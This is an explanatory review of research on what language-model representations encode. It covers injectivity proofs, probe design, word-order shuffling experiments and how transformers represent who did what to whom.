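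The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. Every operation in the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two texts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where it is zero, and they show that gradient descent can't move the weights into that set. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, so the result extends from one pair of texts to all pairs.

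Someone could still break the property deliberately, for example by giving two words identical input vectors. In ordinary models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no exceptions among about 5 billion pairs of texts. However, the representations of different texts can be very close together. The smallest distance between two of them was 0.001 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.620 in its last.

They also recovered the text, with an algorithm called SIPIT. It tries first tokens until one makes the model reproduce the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. On 100 texts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors, in 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the vector of every token at one layer, whereas a sentence embedding is a single vector. The proof implies that the last vector alone identifies the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient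 way of recovering the text from that vector to future work.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) followed this up with a slower search on short texts, using the same model. The search recovered most of the texts exactly, and nearly all of them when it ran longer and checked more candidates. It rarely failed on names and technical terms. Most errors were on common words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose input vectors lie close together. Semantic roles often depend on small words such as "was" and "by", so information about roles can be present and still take effort to retrieve.

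The proof does not cover averages of fixed word vectors, which lose word order, or embeddings that average a transformer's token vectors. Słowikowski and Majewski note that it also does not cover models such as BERT, which process text in both directions.

Where the proof does apply, a probe for semantic role measures how easy the information is to read. A score at chance doesn't show that the information is missing, and a high score only confirms that it is present, which the proof already established.

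### Choosing the probe

How easily a property can be decoded from a representation depends on the probe, so probing results have to be reported with the probe used. Hewitt and Liang observed that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. The most accurate probe would eventually produce the same result for every such representation, so it is poorly suited to comparing them. But a very weak probe may miss a property that the model stores in a slightly more complex form.

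Hewitt and colleagues treat the probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which a representation encodes a property. A linear probe, for example, tests whether a weighted sum of the representation's components can predict the property. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the correct labels, so a more complex probe lowers the total only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds.

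*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives a restriction on probe families from the models being probed. It proves that, under certain conditions, if two models give identical outputs, a matrix multiplication and a shift convert one model's final vectors into the other's. For each probe in a family, the family should therefore contain one that gives the same results on the converted vectors, or a property could seem readable in one model and not in its equivalent. Probes that may use only a few of a vector's numbers do not meet this requirement, because the conversion can spread a property over all the numbers.

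Lee and Kondor show that, among families with a fixed, finite number of adjustable weights whose members can be added and rescaled, only polynomials up to a chosen degree pass. Linear probes have degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of numbers, which the linear probe lacked in the role illustration, where the meaning of noun order depended on "by". In one of their tests, on agreement between words, a simple degree-2 probe beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points on a ranking measure where guessing scores 50. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence about properties that depend on how two facts combine, as semantic role does. Reporting results for both degrees would show whether the missing products explain the failure.

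### Word distance in probes for syntax

A well-chosen probe can still rely on a surface variable that the researchers didn't control for. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found this problem in structural probes, which reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree from its word vectors. A structural probe learns a linear transformation that puts two words' vectors close together if few grammatical links separate the words. A program then joins the words with the closest vectors into a predicted tree. Words with a direct grammatical link are often neighbours in the sentence, so a probe can get many links right by favouring nearby words.

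Probes trained on ordinary English text, using vectors from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, were also tested on controlled sentences. In one of these, "the mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points.

A non-subject noun next to the verb also caused errors. In sentences like "the mouse by the cat moves", the probes often linked "moves" to "cat", and they produced more wrong trees than correct ones. Nested clauses showed this bias toward linking nearby words even more clearly. In "the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are the most deeply nested but also the closest together, and the probes did best on such pairs. How predictable the words were had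 little effect.

Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which teaches the probe to expect such links. Some of the errors may instead come from the language models, or from syntax that a linear probe can't read. The probes still did far better than a baseline that used only the distance between words, so distance does not explain their whole score. A conditional test that gave this distance to both probes would measure what the vectors add to it, but the test sentences would need enough distant links to show the difference.

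## Models trained on shuffled sentences

Another kind of baseline changes the training text. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained language models on sentences with scrambled word order. On standard benchmarks, the model trained on the most heavily scrambled text scored on average only 3.3 points below a normally trained one, and models trained on scrambled text did better than the normal model on seven of Conneau and colleagues' ten probing tasks. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the scrambled text still contained traces of word order and that harder benchmarks do require word order.

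### How the shuffling works

All the models are versions of RoBERTa with 125 million weights. RoBERTa learns by predicting hidden words from the other words in a text, a process called pre-training. A transformer of this type has no built-in way to represent word order, so it gives each token a position embedding, a learned vector that marks its place in the text.

The most thorough scheme moves every word in a sentence to a new position. "The dog that bit the man ran away" might become "man away the ran dog bit that the". Other schemes keep random runs of two, three or four neighbouring words together and shuffle the pieces. With runs of four, the result might be "ran that bit the man away the dog". Every scheme keeps words in their original sentence, so a model can still learn which words tend to occur together.

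Sinha and colleagues added three control models. One was trained on words drawn at random from the whole corpus according to their frequency, which removes information about which words occur together. Another was trained on normal text but had no position embeddings, so it treated each text as a bag of words. The third had random weights.

They then fine-tuned each model, training all its weights further on labelled examples of a task. These examples were in normal word order, so a model trained only on scrambled sentences until then could still learn about order at this stage.

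### Benchmark scores after fine-tuning

The table gives accuracy in per cent on five of the tasks. "Shuffled" is the model trained on individually shuffled words.

| Task | Normal | Runs of four | Shuffled | No positions | Random words | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.8 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
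| Inference (MNLI) | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 73.6 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 54.8 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| Paraphrases with swapped words (PAWS) | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Some of these scores are weak evidence about the effect of any kind of pre-training. On duplicate questions, the model without pre-training reached 81.5% after fine-tuning, and pre-training added only ten points.

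The PAWS result is more surprising because the dataset's sentence pairs share nearly all their words, whether or not they mean the same thing. The shuffled model must have used word order to score 89.7%, which it could learn to do during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences as well, the shuffled model's score fell to 73.3% and the normal model's to 72.0%, so both relied on fine-tuning to learn how word order matters in the task. Shuffling the fine-tuning text made little difference on duplicate questions.

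Sinha and colleagues also tested how efficiently the models learned from smaller samples, starting with 64 examples. On PAWS, normal pre-training had a clear advantage over pre-training on shuffled sentences, which was largest with the smallest samples and shrank with more data. Fine-tuning on a large dataset can therefore hide what a model failed to learn in pre-training.

### What the probing tasks measure

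The probing experiment removes this complication by freezing the models. Sinha and colleagues trained probes on the final layer's embeddings of normal sentences, with these results in per cent:

| Task | Normal | Runs of four | Shuffled | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surface** | | | | |
| Length | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Word content | 31.8 | 57.8 | 64.0 | 36.6 |
| **Syntactic** | | | | |
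| Tree depth | 36.0 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 32.5 |
| Top constituents | 78.3 | 72.5 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
| Bigram shift | 81.8 | 76.1 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| **Semantic** | | | | |
| Tense | 87.8 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Subject number | 85.1 | 85.7 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| Object number | 75.9 | 83.0 | 83.4 | 66.6 |
| Odd man out | 58.4 | 58.9 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Coordination inversion | 70.9 | 61.3 | 57.0 | 56.3 |

The normal model beat all four shuffled models on two of the three syntactic tasks, one of the five semantic tasks and neither of the two surface tasks. This count slightly understates how well it did, because it had to beat the best of the four on each task, and it lost by less than a point on tense, subject number and odd man out.

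The random-words model shows how much of the benefit of pre-training depends on word order. On tense, normal pre-training raised the score from 68.5% to 87.8%, and shuffled pre-training raised it just as far, so knowing which words occur together was enough for this task. On bigram shift, normal pre-training added 24 points and shuffled pre-training added one. On coordination inversion, the gains were about 15 points with normal pre-training and one with shuffled.

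The odd-man-out task is a poor test of word order, even though averaged word vectors score close to chance on it. Pre-training on shuffled sentences raised scores by 6.4 points, compared with 8.3 for normal pre-training. A randomly substituted noun can stand out whatever the word order, because it rarely occurs with the other words in the sentence.

Word content was also twice as easy to identify in the shuffled model as in the normal one, which may explain why the shuffled model did better on object number. The shuffled model's scores on tense, subject number and object number are all within four points of the 2018 scores for averaged word vectors.

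If a model trained on shuffled sentences matches a normally trained one on a "syntactic" or "semantic" task, the normal model's score is weak evidence that it uses word order to understand sentences. It may still do so, because the two models could reach the same answers in different ways. The comparison also covers only the final layer, and the normal model may represent syntactic and semantic properties better in earlier layers.

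Sinha and colleagues found a similar problem with probes for grammatical links. A small neural probe recovered 80.4% of the links in one collection of English texts from the normal model and 69.3% from the shuffled one. When they replaced the probe with a much more powerful parser, the scores were 90.9% for the normal model and 91.2% for the shuffled one. Even the random-words model scored 90.5%, so the parser had learned nearly all of the task itself.

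Tests without a trained probe separated the models more clearly. One measured how often a model gave the correct singular or plural verb a higher probability than the wrong form when another noun came between the subject and the verb. The normal model did so 91.2% of the time, the model trained on runs of four 66.9%, and the shuffled model 59.0%. The shuffled models gave both verb forms very low probabilities, so part of this gap may come from their unfamiliarity with normal sentences.

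### Order that survived the shuffling

Ravishankar and colleagues found that a model trained on shuffled sentences had still learned something about how positions relate to each other. A model would have no reason to learn such relations, for example that the sixth and seventh positions are neighbours, if shuffling removed all information about order. The researchers gave a linear probe the final-layer vectors of two words from a normal sentence and trained it to predict which came first. With 2,000 training examples, the probe scored 81.5% on the model trained on normal sentences, 66.0% on the one trained on shuffled sentences and 50.4% on the one without position embeddings.

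They traced this information to three sources. First, Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the words before RoBERTa split the less common ones into pieces. The pieces of a word such as "jimsonweed" therefore stayed together in order, which taught the model that adjacent positions belong together.

Second, some neighbouring words stay neighbours by chance. In a completely random shuffle of n words, a given word has a 1/n probability of still being directly followed by its original neighbour. That is 20% in a five-word sentence but only 4% in a 25-word sentence, so shorter sentences tend to keep more of their original word order.

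The third source is sentence length. Some words, such as "thank", are more common in short sentences, so the words in a sentence are related to how many positions it has.

To test these explanations, Ravishankar and colleagues trained much smaller models on 100,000 sentences and examined their position embeddings. Shuffling after splitting words into tokens weakened the pattern of similarity between nearby positions. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled tokens across the whole corpus while keeping the original sentence lengths. Some of it returned when they drew random words from one distribution for short sentences and another for long ones, so a model can learn something about position just from a link between vocabulary and sentence length.

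These small models were unsuitable for the benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show how much the leaks contributed to the shuffled model's scores. The leaked information was also mostly local. A model could learn from it how far apart two positions are, but not that the agent of an English active sentence usually comes before the verb. It could learn that later from normal fine-tuning text, and more easily if its position embeddings already worked. This would help explain why the shuffled model reached 89.7% on PAWS while the model without position embeddings stayed at 57.2%.

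A model might also learn to reverse the shuffling. Sinha and colleagues first used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length could be rearranged in the same way. To test for this, they trained another model with varying seeds, and its scores were similar on most tasks. The check was worthwhile because *Mission* (2024) later found that GPT-2 learns fixed rearrangements more easily than random ones.

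Larger models are better at learning fixed rearrangements, but not random ones. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained existing models further on shuffled text and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. A fixed shuffle raised perplexity by 22% for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and by 17% with 14 billion. A random shuffle raised it by 34% and 39%, respectively. Some of the increase from random shuffling is unavoidable, because no model can predict a random order.

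### Tasks that need word order

Ravishankar and colleagues also ran the models on harder benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Normal | Shuffled | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| Word senses in context (WiC) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| Pronouns (WSC) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
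| Pronoun-style choices (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| Reading comprehension (ReCoRD) | 72.8 | 60.4 | 23.5 |

The pronoun tasks show why order matters. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader has to know who did the explaining to work out who "he" is, and without word order it could be either man. On WSC, the shuffled model did no better than the model without position embeddings. On WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, its advantage over guessing was less than half the normal model's.

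WinoGrande and ReCoRD also had some of the largest gaps, and the creators of both datasets had filtered out examples that models could solve from word associations. This filtering seems to make a benchmark more dependent on word order. COPA's small gap is harder to interpret, because the normal model scored only 61.6%, which left little room for a drop.

The original claim was that pre-training succeeds mostly because models learn which words occur together. This holds up well for the easier benchmarks and most of the ten probing tasks, where learning normal English order during pre-training added little. It fails for verb agreement, pronouns, and probing tasks such as bigram shift. The results also don't show that models can do without order altogether, since the model without position embeddings did far worse than the shuffled one on nearly every task. In *Word Order and World Knowledge*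 (2024), the shuffled models also differed only slightly from the normal one on word analogies, but the paper doesn't establish whether analogies need no order or whether enough order survived the shuffling.

### Shuffling the test sentence instead

Shuffling only the sentences used to test a normally trained model takes much less computation than training a model on shuffled sentences. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) did this in *Out of Order* with classifiers based on BERT and two similar models. They selected examples the classifiers had answered correctly, with equal numbers for each of the two possible answers, and shuffled one sentence in each example. On five of six tasks, 76% to 89% of the answers stayed correct. On the sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%.

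Swapping just two nouns, which often changes the meaning but leaves the sentence looking grammatical, had even less effect. On the same five tasks, 86% to 98% of answers stayed the same. Some of the unchanged answers were still correct, because a film review can remain positive after two of its nouns are swapped.

*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) reported that for 98.7% of MNLI examples, at least one of 100 shuffled versions received the correct label. This is weak evidence that the model ignores word order, because a program choosing randomly among the three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. The average accuracy over all the shuffled versions is more informative, and it was 68.1% for the normally trained RoBERTa in the pre-training study.

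That study also varied whether the fine-tuning and test sentences were shuffled. For the same normally pre-trained model, the accuracy was:

| Fine-tuning text | Test text | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Normal | Shuffled | 68.1% | 62.2% |
| Shuffled | Normal | 83.0% | 72.0% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 80.0% | 65.2% |

Shuffling only the test sentences lowered the MNLI score by 18 points, but fine-tuning on shuffled sentences recovered 12 of them. Most of the loss therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with shuffled text, not from missing information. A drop on shuffled test sentences can overstate how much a task depends on word order. On PAWS, fine-tuning on shuffled sentences recovered only 3 of 32 points, because the shuffled pairs no longer contain the word order needed for the answer.

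An unchanged answer after shuffling is also ambiguous, because the model may have worked out the original order from the words. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to restore scrambled sentences. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can be the thrower, but 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", where either name could come first. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) found that shuffling lowered scores on nearly all the benchmark tasks it tested, but that most or all of the loss disappeared when a language model first inferred the original order.

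Chen and colleagues also found that RoBERTa's answers tended to stay the same when the original sentence was easier to recover. The effect varied greatly between tasks, and its overall 95% interval narrowly included zero. COPA was among the most sensitive tasks, even though shuffled pre-training had barely lowered its score. The two methods can give different results because shuffling the training text tests whether a model needs to learn normal word order in pre-training to do a task, while shuffling the test sentence tests whether a trained model's answer depends on that sentence's order. A model that learned about order only in fine-tuning can still depend on it.

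### Shuffling in blocks

Shuffling every word destroys both the order of words within phrases and the order of the phrases. To separate the two, Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, cut texts into blocks of eight, four, two or one words and shuffled the blocks. They averaged each text's token vectors and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages for the original and shuffled versions, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

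For T5, a transformer language model, the similarity fell steadily from 0.906 when blocks of eight words were shuffled to 0.729 when single words were. For BERT, it fell from 0.890 to 0.724. These averages of contextual vectors therefore depend on word order within short phrases as well as on the order of longer stretches.

The baseline, an average of T5's fixed token vectors, scored close to 0.90 at every block size. It should have scored exactly 1, because shuffling vectors doesn't change their average. The texts must have differed in something besides order, perhaps in how the program split them into tokens or cut them to length. If the same difference affected the contextual vectors, T5's score of 0.906 for blocks of eight might not reflect any sensitivity to order, and only the further fall to 0.729 would be good evidence that T5 is sensitive to it.

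Du and Ma warn that the result also depends on how the token vectors are combined. The fixed vectors look insensitive to order when averaged, but the similarity of the first token's vector drops sharply after shuffling because a different word comes first. Averages from GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed less than those from T5 and BERT. RoBERTa still keeps some word-order information, since a probe on a normally trained RoBERTa detected swapped neighbours 81.8% of the time. A probe can pick out a small part of the vector, whereas cosine similarity measures the change in the whole vector. Du and Ma therefore recommend testing order with the pooling method that the application will use.

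## Who did what to whom in transformer language models

No encoder in the 2018 tests scored above 64% on semantic role. Later results for transformers depend on which part of the model researchers examine. Four language models gave more similar vectors to "the lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" than to an active sentence and its passive equivalent. But one component of BERT could tell whether roles were the same or reversed 79% of the time, and a much larger model answered 99% of direct questions about roles correctly.

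### When the words give the role away

Anyone given only the words "chopped", "chef" and "onion" will guess that the chef did the chopping. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) cite experiments in English and Russian in which people correctly guessed which of two nouns was the subject without seeing the word order. A probe can make the same guess from word content in ordinary sentences, so a high score doesn't show that a model uses word order.

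Papadimitriou and colleagues tested grammatical role, meaning whether a noun is the subject or the object of its verb. Their probe received the contextual vector of one noun instead of a vector for the whole sentence. It had one hidden layer of 64 units and was trained on 864 subjects and 864 objects from grammatically annotated texts. They trained a separate probe for each layer of BERT and GPT-2, and another for each model's initial fixed word vectors.

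The fixed-vector probe provided a word-content baseline for every noun. A noun counted as prototypical if this probe predicted its actual role. "Onion" would be prototypical as an object but not as a subject. By definition, then, word content alone is right about every prototypical noun and no others. If 85 of 100 test nouns are prototypical, word content alone scores 85%, so a layer that also scores 85% may have added nothing. On the other 15 nouns, word content alone scores 0%. A layer that had merely lost information about the words would drift towards 50% on these nouns, so only a score above 50% is evidence that the layer uses context.

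For prototypical nouns, probe accuracy was high in every layer. For other nouns, it was low in the early layers and rose gradually, and the probes became accurate only after the middle of the network. An average over all nouns would have hidden this difference because prototypical nouns are common.

The probes might still rely on which other words are in the sentence rather than on their order. To check, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped subjects and objects, producing sentences such as "A hand raises her girl". In the higher layers, the same probes classified nouns accurately in the original and swapped sentences. The two versions contain the same words, so the noun vectors must reflect word order.

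Probes were also trained and tested on sentences scrambled so that no word moved more than two places. They scored close to chance on non-prototypical nouns, so knowing that a noun comes early in the sentence is not enough to identify it as the subject. But this scrambling can also put the subject after its verb, turning "the onion chopped the chef" into "chopped the onion chef the". The test therefore doesn't rule out the simple rule that the noun before the verb is its subject, which is usually right for transitive verbs in English.

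These results rule out word content as the whole explanation, but they don't separate word order from semantic role. The near-perfect subject and object probes in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* don't separate the two either. Every sentence there has the form "the actor will see the chef", so the subject is always both the first noun and the agent.

### Same roles or same structure

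Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, separated role from order by using passives. They wrote 94 active sentences in which either person could plausibly be the agent, and made four versions of each. For "the lawyer saved the author", these were:

| Version | Roles | Structure | Main words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer. | Same | Active | Synonyms |
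| The author was saved by the lawyer. | Same | Passive | Same |
| The author saved the lawyer. | Reversed | Active | Same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | Reversed | Passive | Synonyms |

They tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have between 110 million and 8 billion weights. For GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, they represented each sentence by the vector of its final full stop, because only the last token in these models can draw on all the others. For BERT, they used the vector of the marker that opens the text. They rescaled each number in the vectors using its mean and spread over a large set of other sentences, so that a few large values would not dominate. Then they calculated the cosine similarity between each original sentence and its four versions.

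In all four models, the original sentence was usually closer to the version with reversed roles than to its passive, which is the opposite of what would happen if roles mattered most. The 95% intervals for how often this would happen with a new set of sentences were 95–100% for BERT, 88–98% for GPT-2, 77–91% for Llama 2 and 87–97% for Persimmon. The finding held across layers, and averaging the token vectors gave similar results.

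People's judgements showed the opposite pattern. Denning and colleagues analysed ratings from 117 participants, who scored pairs of sentences from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical), with other pairs included to disguise the purpose of the study. Participants rated the passive as more similar to the original than the reversed sentence was. They rated the passive about as similar to the original as the active version with synonyms, and the reversed sentence no more similar than the version with everything changed.

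Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' vectors more than roles do. However, word content could produce the same result. The reversed sentence has the same words as the original, so an average of fixed word vectors would give the pair a similarity of 1. The passive adds "was" and "by", which would lower its similarity slightly. The active version with synonyms would probably come next, and the passive with synonyms last. All four models ranked the versions in this order.

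The experiment therefore doesn't show whether shared structure or shared words made the reversed sentences so similar. Shared words are a common reason for high cosine similarity. Either way, reversing the roles changed these vectors less than making the sentence passive did.

### Twelve ways to describe a gift

Cosine similarity depends on every number in the vector, so it could miss role information that affects only a few of them. In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues trained classifiers to look for such information. Their sentences describe one person giving something to another, with the giver as the agent and the receiver as the patient. The 1,200 sentences combine 12 structures, two role assignments and 50 sets of words.

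Each classifier compared two sentences from the same set and had to decide whether they had the same roles or opposite ones. With only simple actives and passives, noun order and the word "by" would be enough to answer. The extra structures were meant to defeat this shortcut:

| Structures | Example | Person mentioned first | "By"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six actives | It was the milk that the man gave the woman. | Giver | No |
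| One active | It was the woman who the man gave the milk to. | Receiver | No |
| Five passives | The milk was given to the woman by the man. | Receiver | Yes |

A classifier could also do well by memorising how particular structures relate to each other. To prevent this, Denning and colleagues trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two. They repeated this for all 66 pairs of held-out structures, each time with 9,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs.

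They first gave the classifiers the models' hidden units, the numbers that make up a layer's vectors, using the same single token as before. Accuracy was often significantly above 50% but mostly below 60%. The best layer, GPT-2's fifth, averaged about 63%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the held-out structures, and it was at or below chance on nearly 35% of the tests.

They then tested BERT's attention heads. For each word, an attention head assigns weights to the words in the text and uses them to mix information from other words into that word's vector. The other three models' heads can use only earlier words, so they didn't suit this test. The best of BERT's 144 heads, in layer 11 of 12, scored 79%.

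For comparison, Denning and colleagues report a human figure of 70.3%. This is the share of participants who rated sentence pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles, when the sentences differed in one or two structural features. It is not an accuracy score, because nobody asked the participants to identify the roles. Someone who understood both sentences in a reversed pair could still rate them as similar because they describe the same people and objects.

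### How far noun order and "by" can go

The 12 structures don't rule out the shortcut as thoroughly as intended. The rule "the first person is the giver unless the sentence contains 'by'" works for all of them except "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". The rule gets a comparison wrong when one of the two sentences has that structure, as in 11 of the 66 pairs of structures. It would therefore score 55/66, or 83%, which is higher than the score of BERT's best head.

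But the head does not seem to follow this rule, which would score 100% on 55 of the held-out tests and 0% on the other 11. The head's 95% interval for average accuracy was 78.4% to 80.1%, which implies that its scores on the 66 tests had a typical spread of only three or four points. It also scored between 78% and 80% whether the two structures differed in zero, one, two or three of the features that Denning and colleagues varied. GPT-2's uneven results look more like those of a classifier whose rule works for some structures and not others.

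A slightly different rule, that the giver is the person directly before "gave" or the person after "by", works for all 12 structures and is also compatible with the head's steady score. In "the man who helped the woman gave her the milk", the woman comes directly before "gave", but the man is the giver. Sentences like this would show whether the head tracks roles or adjacent words.

### Attention heads and hidden units

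Denning and colleagues also looked at what the best head attends to. The verb and the thing being given both attended more to the agent than to the patient. The patient also attended more to the agent than the agent did to the patient. These patterns held across most of the structures, wherever the two people appeared in the sentence.

The setup gave the attention heads an advantage over the hidden units. For each sentence, the researchers picked out the words for the two people, the verb and the object, and gave the attention-head classifier ten attention weights between them. The hidden-unit classifier received between 768 and 4,096 numbers from a single token and had to learn to extract the relevant information from them. The difference between 79% and 60% may therefore be partly because the researchers had already selected the relevant words for the attention-head classifier.

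The form of the question also puts the hidden-unit classifier at a disadvantage, because the classifier was linear and received the difference between the two sentences' vectors. Suppose the vector moves by +1 in some direction when the man is the giver and by −1 when the woman is. The difference is then 0 when the roles match and +2 or −2 when they are reversed. A linear classifier has one cut-off, so it can separate 0 from +2 or from −2, but not from both. If the four combinations of givers are equally common, it scores at most 75% even though the vector records the roles perfectly.

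Joining the two vectors instead of subtracting them leaves the same limit. Some reported scores exceed 75%, so the order of the sentences in each pair presumably helped the classifier. A more direct test would have the classifier predict whether a particular person is the giver.

The results are good evidence that BERT's attention distinguishes agents from patients, and that these roles have little influence on the sentence vector. They are weaker evidence that the vector lacks information about the roles. In GPT-2 and similar models, different texts almost always have different final vectors, so the question is how easily a classifier can extract the roles.

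Denning and colleagues also have no word-content or word-order scores for the same vectors. In the 2018 tests, InferSent scored high on word order, so lost word order probably didn't explain its failure on role. For Denning and colleagues' vectors, a low role score could mean that the vector doesn't combine the words into roles, or that it no longer clearly records which words the sentence contained and in what order.

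The four models are also small by current standards. Denning and colleagues chose models trained only to predict words, without later training on human feedback, because they wanted to know what models learn from word prediction alone. Their results provide little evidence about larger models or models with further training.

### Separating sentence structure from meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried to separate structure from meaning in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars" have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. Averaging the vectors of many such sentences should largely cancel out their meanings and leave a vector for their shared structure. To get a vector for meaning, the researchers averaged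 the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages, whose structures differ.

They call these averages centroids. To remove a centroid s from a sentence vector x, they subtract the part of x that points in the same direction:

x′ = x − ((x·s)/(s·s)) s.

If x is (3, 4) and s is (2, 0), the part to subtract is (3, 0). This leaves (0, 4), which has no component in the direction of s.

The researchers then ran two tests on roughly 2,000 sentences. In the first, they used a linear probe to identify each sentence's sequence of parts of speech. In the second, they checked whether each sentence's English paraphrase was among the three closest sentences by cosine similarity. The table gives the best layer's score on each test.

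| Centroid removed | Structure identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Structure | 10% | 90% |
| Meaning of an unrelated sentence | 85% | 83% |
| A different structure | 81% | 85% |

Removing the structure centroid left the probe almost unable to identify structure, and removing the meaning centroid made paraphrases harder to find. Neither removal hurt performance on the other test. Removing a randomly chosen centroid had little effect, so the losses weren't just a side effect of deleting part of the vector.

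The two kinds of information also appeared in different layers. Acevedo and colleagues compared which sentences were nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same nearest neighbours). When they joined the vectors of the last six tokens, sentences with matching structures scored above 0.7 in every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, gave broadly similar results.

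These findings partly agree with those of Denning and colleagues. Both studies found that sentence structure has a strong influence throughout the model. Paraphrases also became slightly easier to find without the structure centroid, as one would expect if differences in structure can make sentences with the same meaning look less alike.

Acevedo and colleagues did not test reversed roles. Picking out the paraphrase of a sentence about rules from sentences on other topics may only require recognising the topic. Their original sentence and its paraphrase, "The rules must be followed with care", also share the words "must" and "rules". The 85% recall could therefore come from vectors that encode little about who did what.

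It is also unclear whether role information would count as structure or meaning in this method. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same parts of speech in the same order, so they have the same structure centroid. Their translations should differ in who bit whom, but those differences might be a small part of the average. Removing structure improved the search for paraphrases but lowered their similarity on the nearest-neighbour measure. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that it may also delete information about where each noun stands relative to the verb, which is needed to work out the roles.

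### Role tests on other models

Several newer studies test semantic roles without reversing them. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained small transformers and tested whether a linear probe could find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. They scored each answer with F1, which measures its overlap with the correct words. Their largest model, with 57 million weights outside its word vectors, scored 44.7. The same design scored 26.1 with untrained transformer layers and 65.8 after full training on the task.

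Pre-trained models of four sizes scored 12 to 19 points above the untrained baseline. Both conditions allowed the word vectors to adapt to the task, so the gain came from the transformer layers. But the test doesn't separate role from word order or from which answer is more plausible. A model could gain many of these points by learning that the noun before the verb usually answers a "who" question.

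Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked for the parts of a model that process semantic roles. In Pythia-1B, 20 components, each an attention head or a feed-forward block, accounted for about 90% of the measured effect for each of the four roles they report in most detail. Their prompts contrasted phrases such as "delivered the package to the" and "delivered the package with the", where the next word should be a destination or an instrument. The preposition alone is enough to tell which role comes next, so these components may be responding to "to" and "with" rather than to who did what.

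Some models still have difficulty with passive sentences. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) used an invented verb, "blorked", to test whether people and models can apply what they learn from active sentences to passive ones, and vice versa. People were about equally accurate on active and passive test sentences, but the models were less accurate on passive ones. The researchers conclude that the models connected the two forms imperfectly or not at all.

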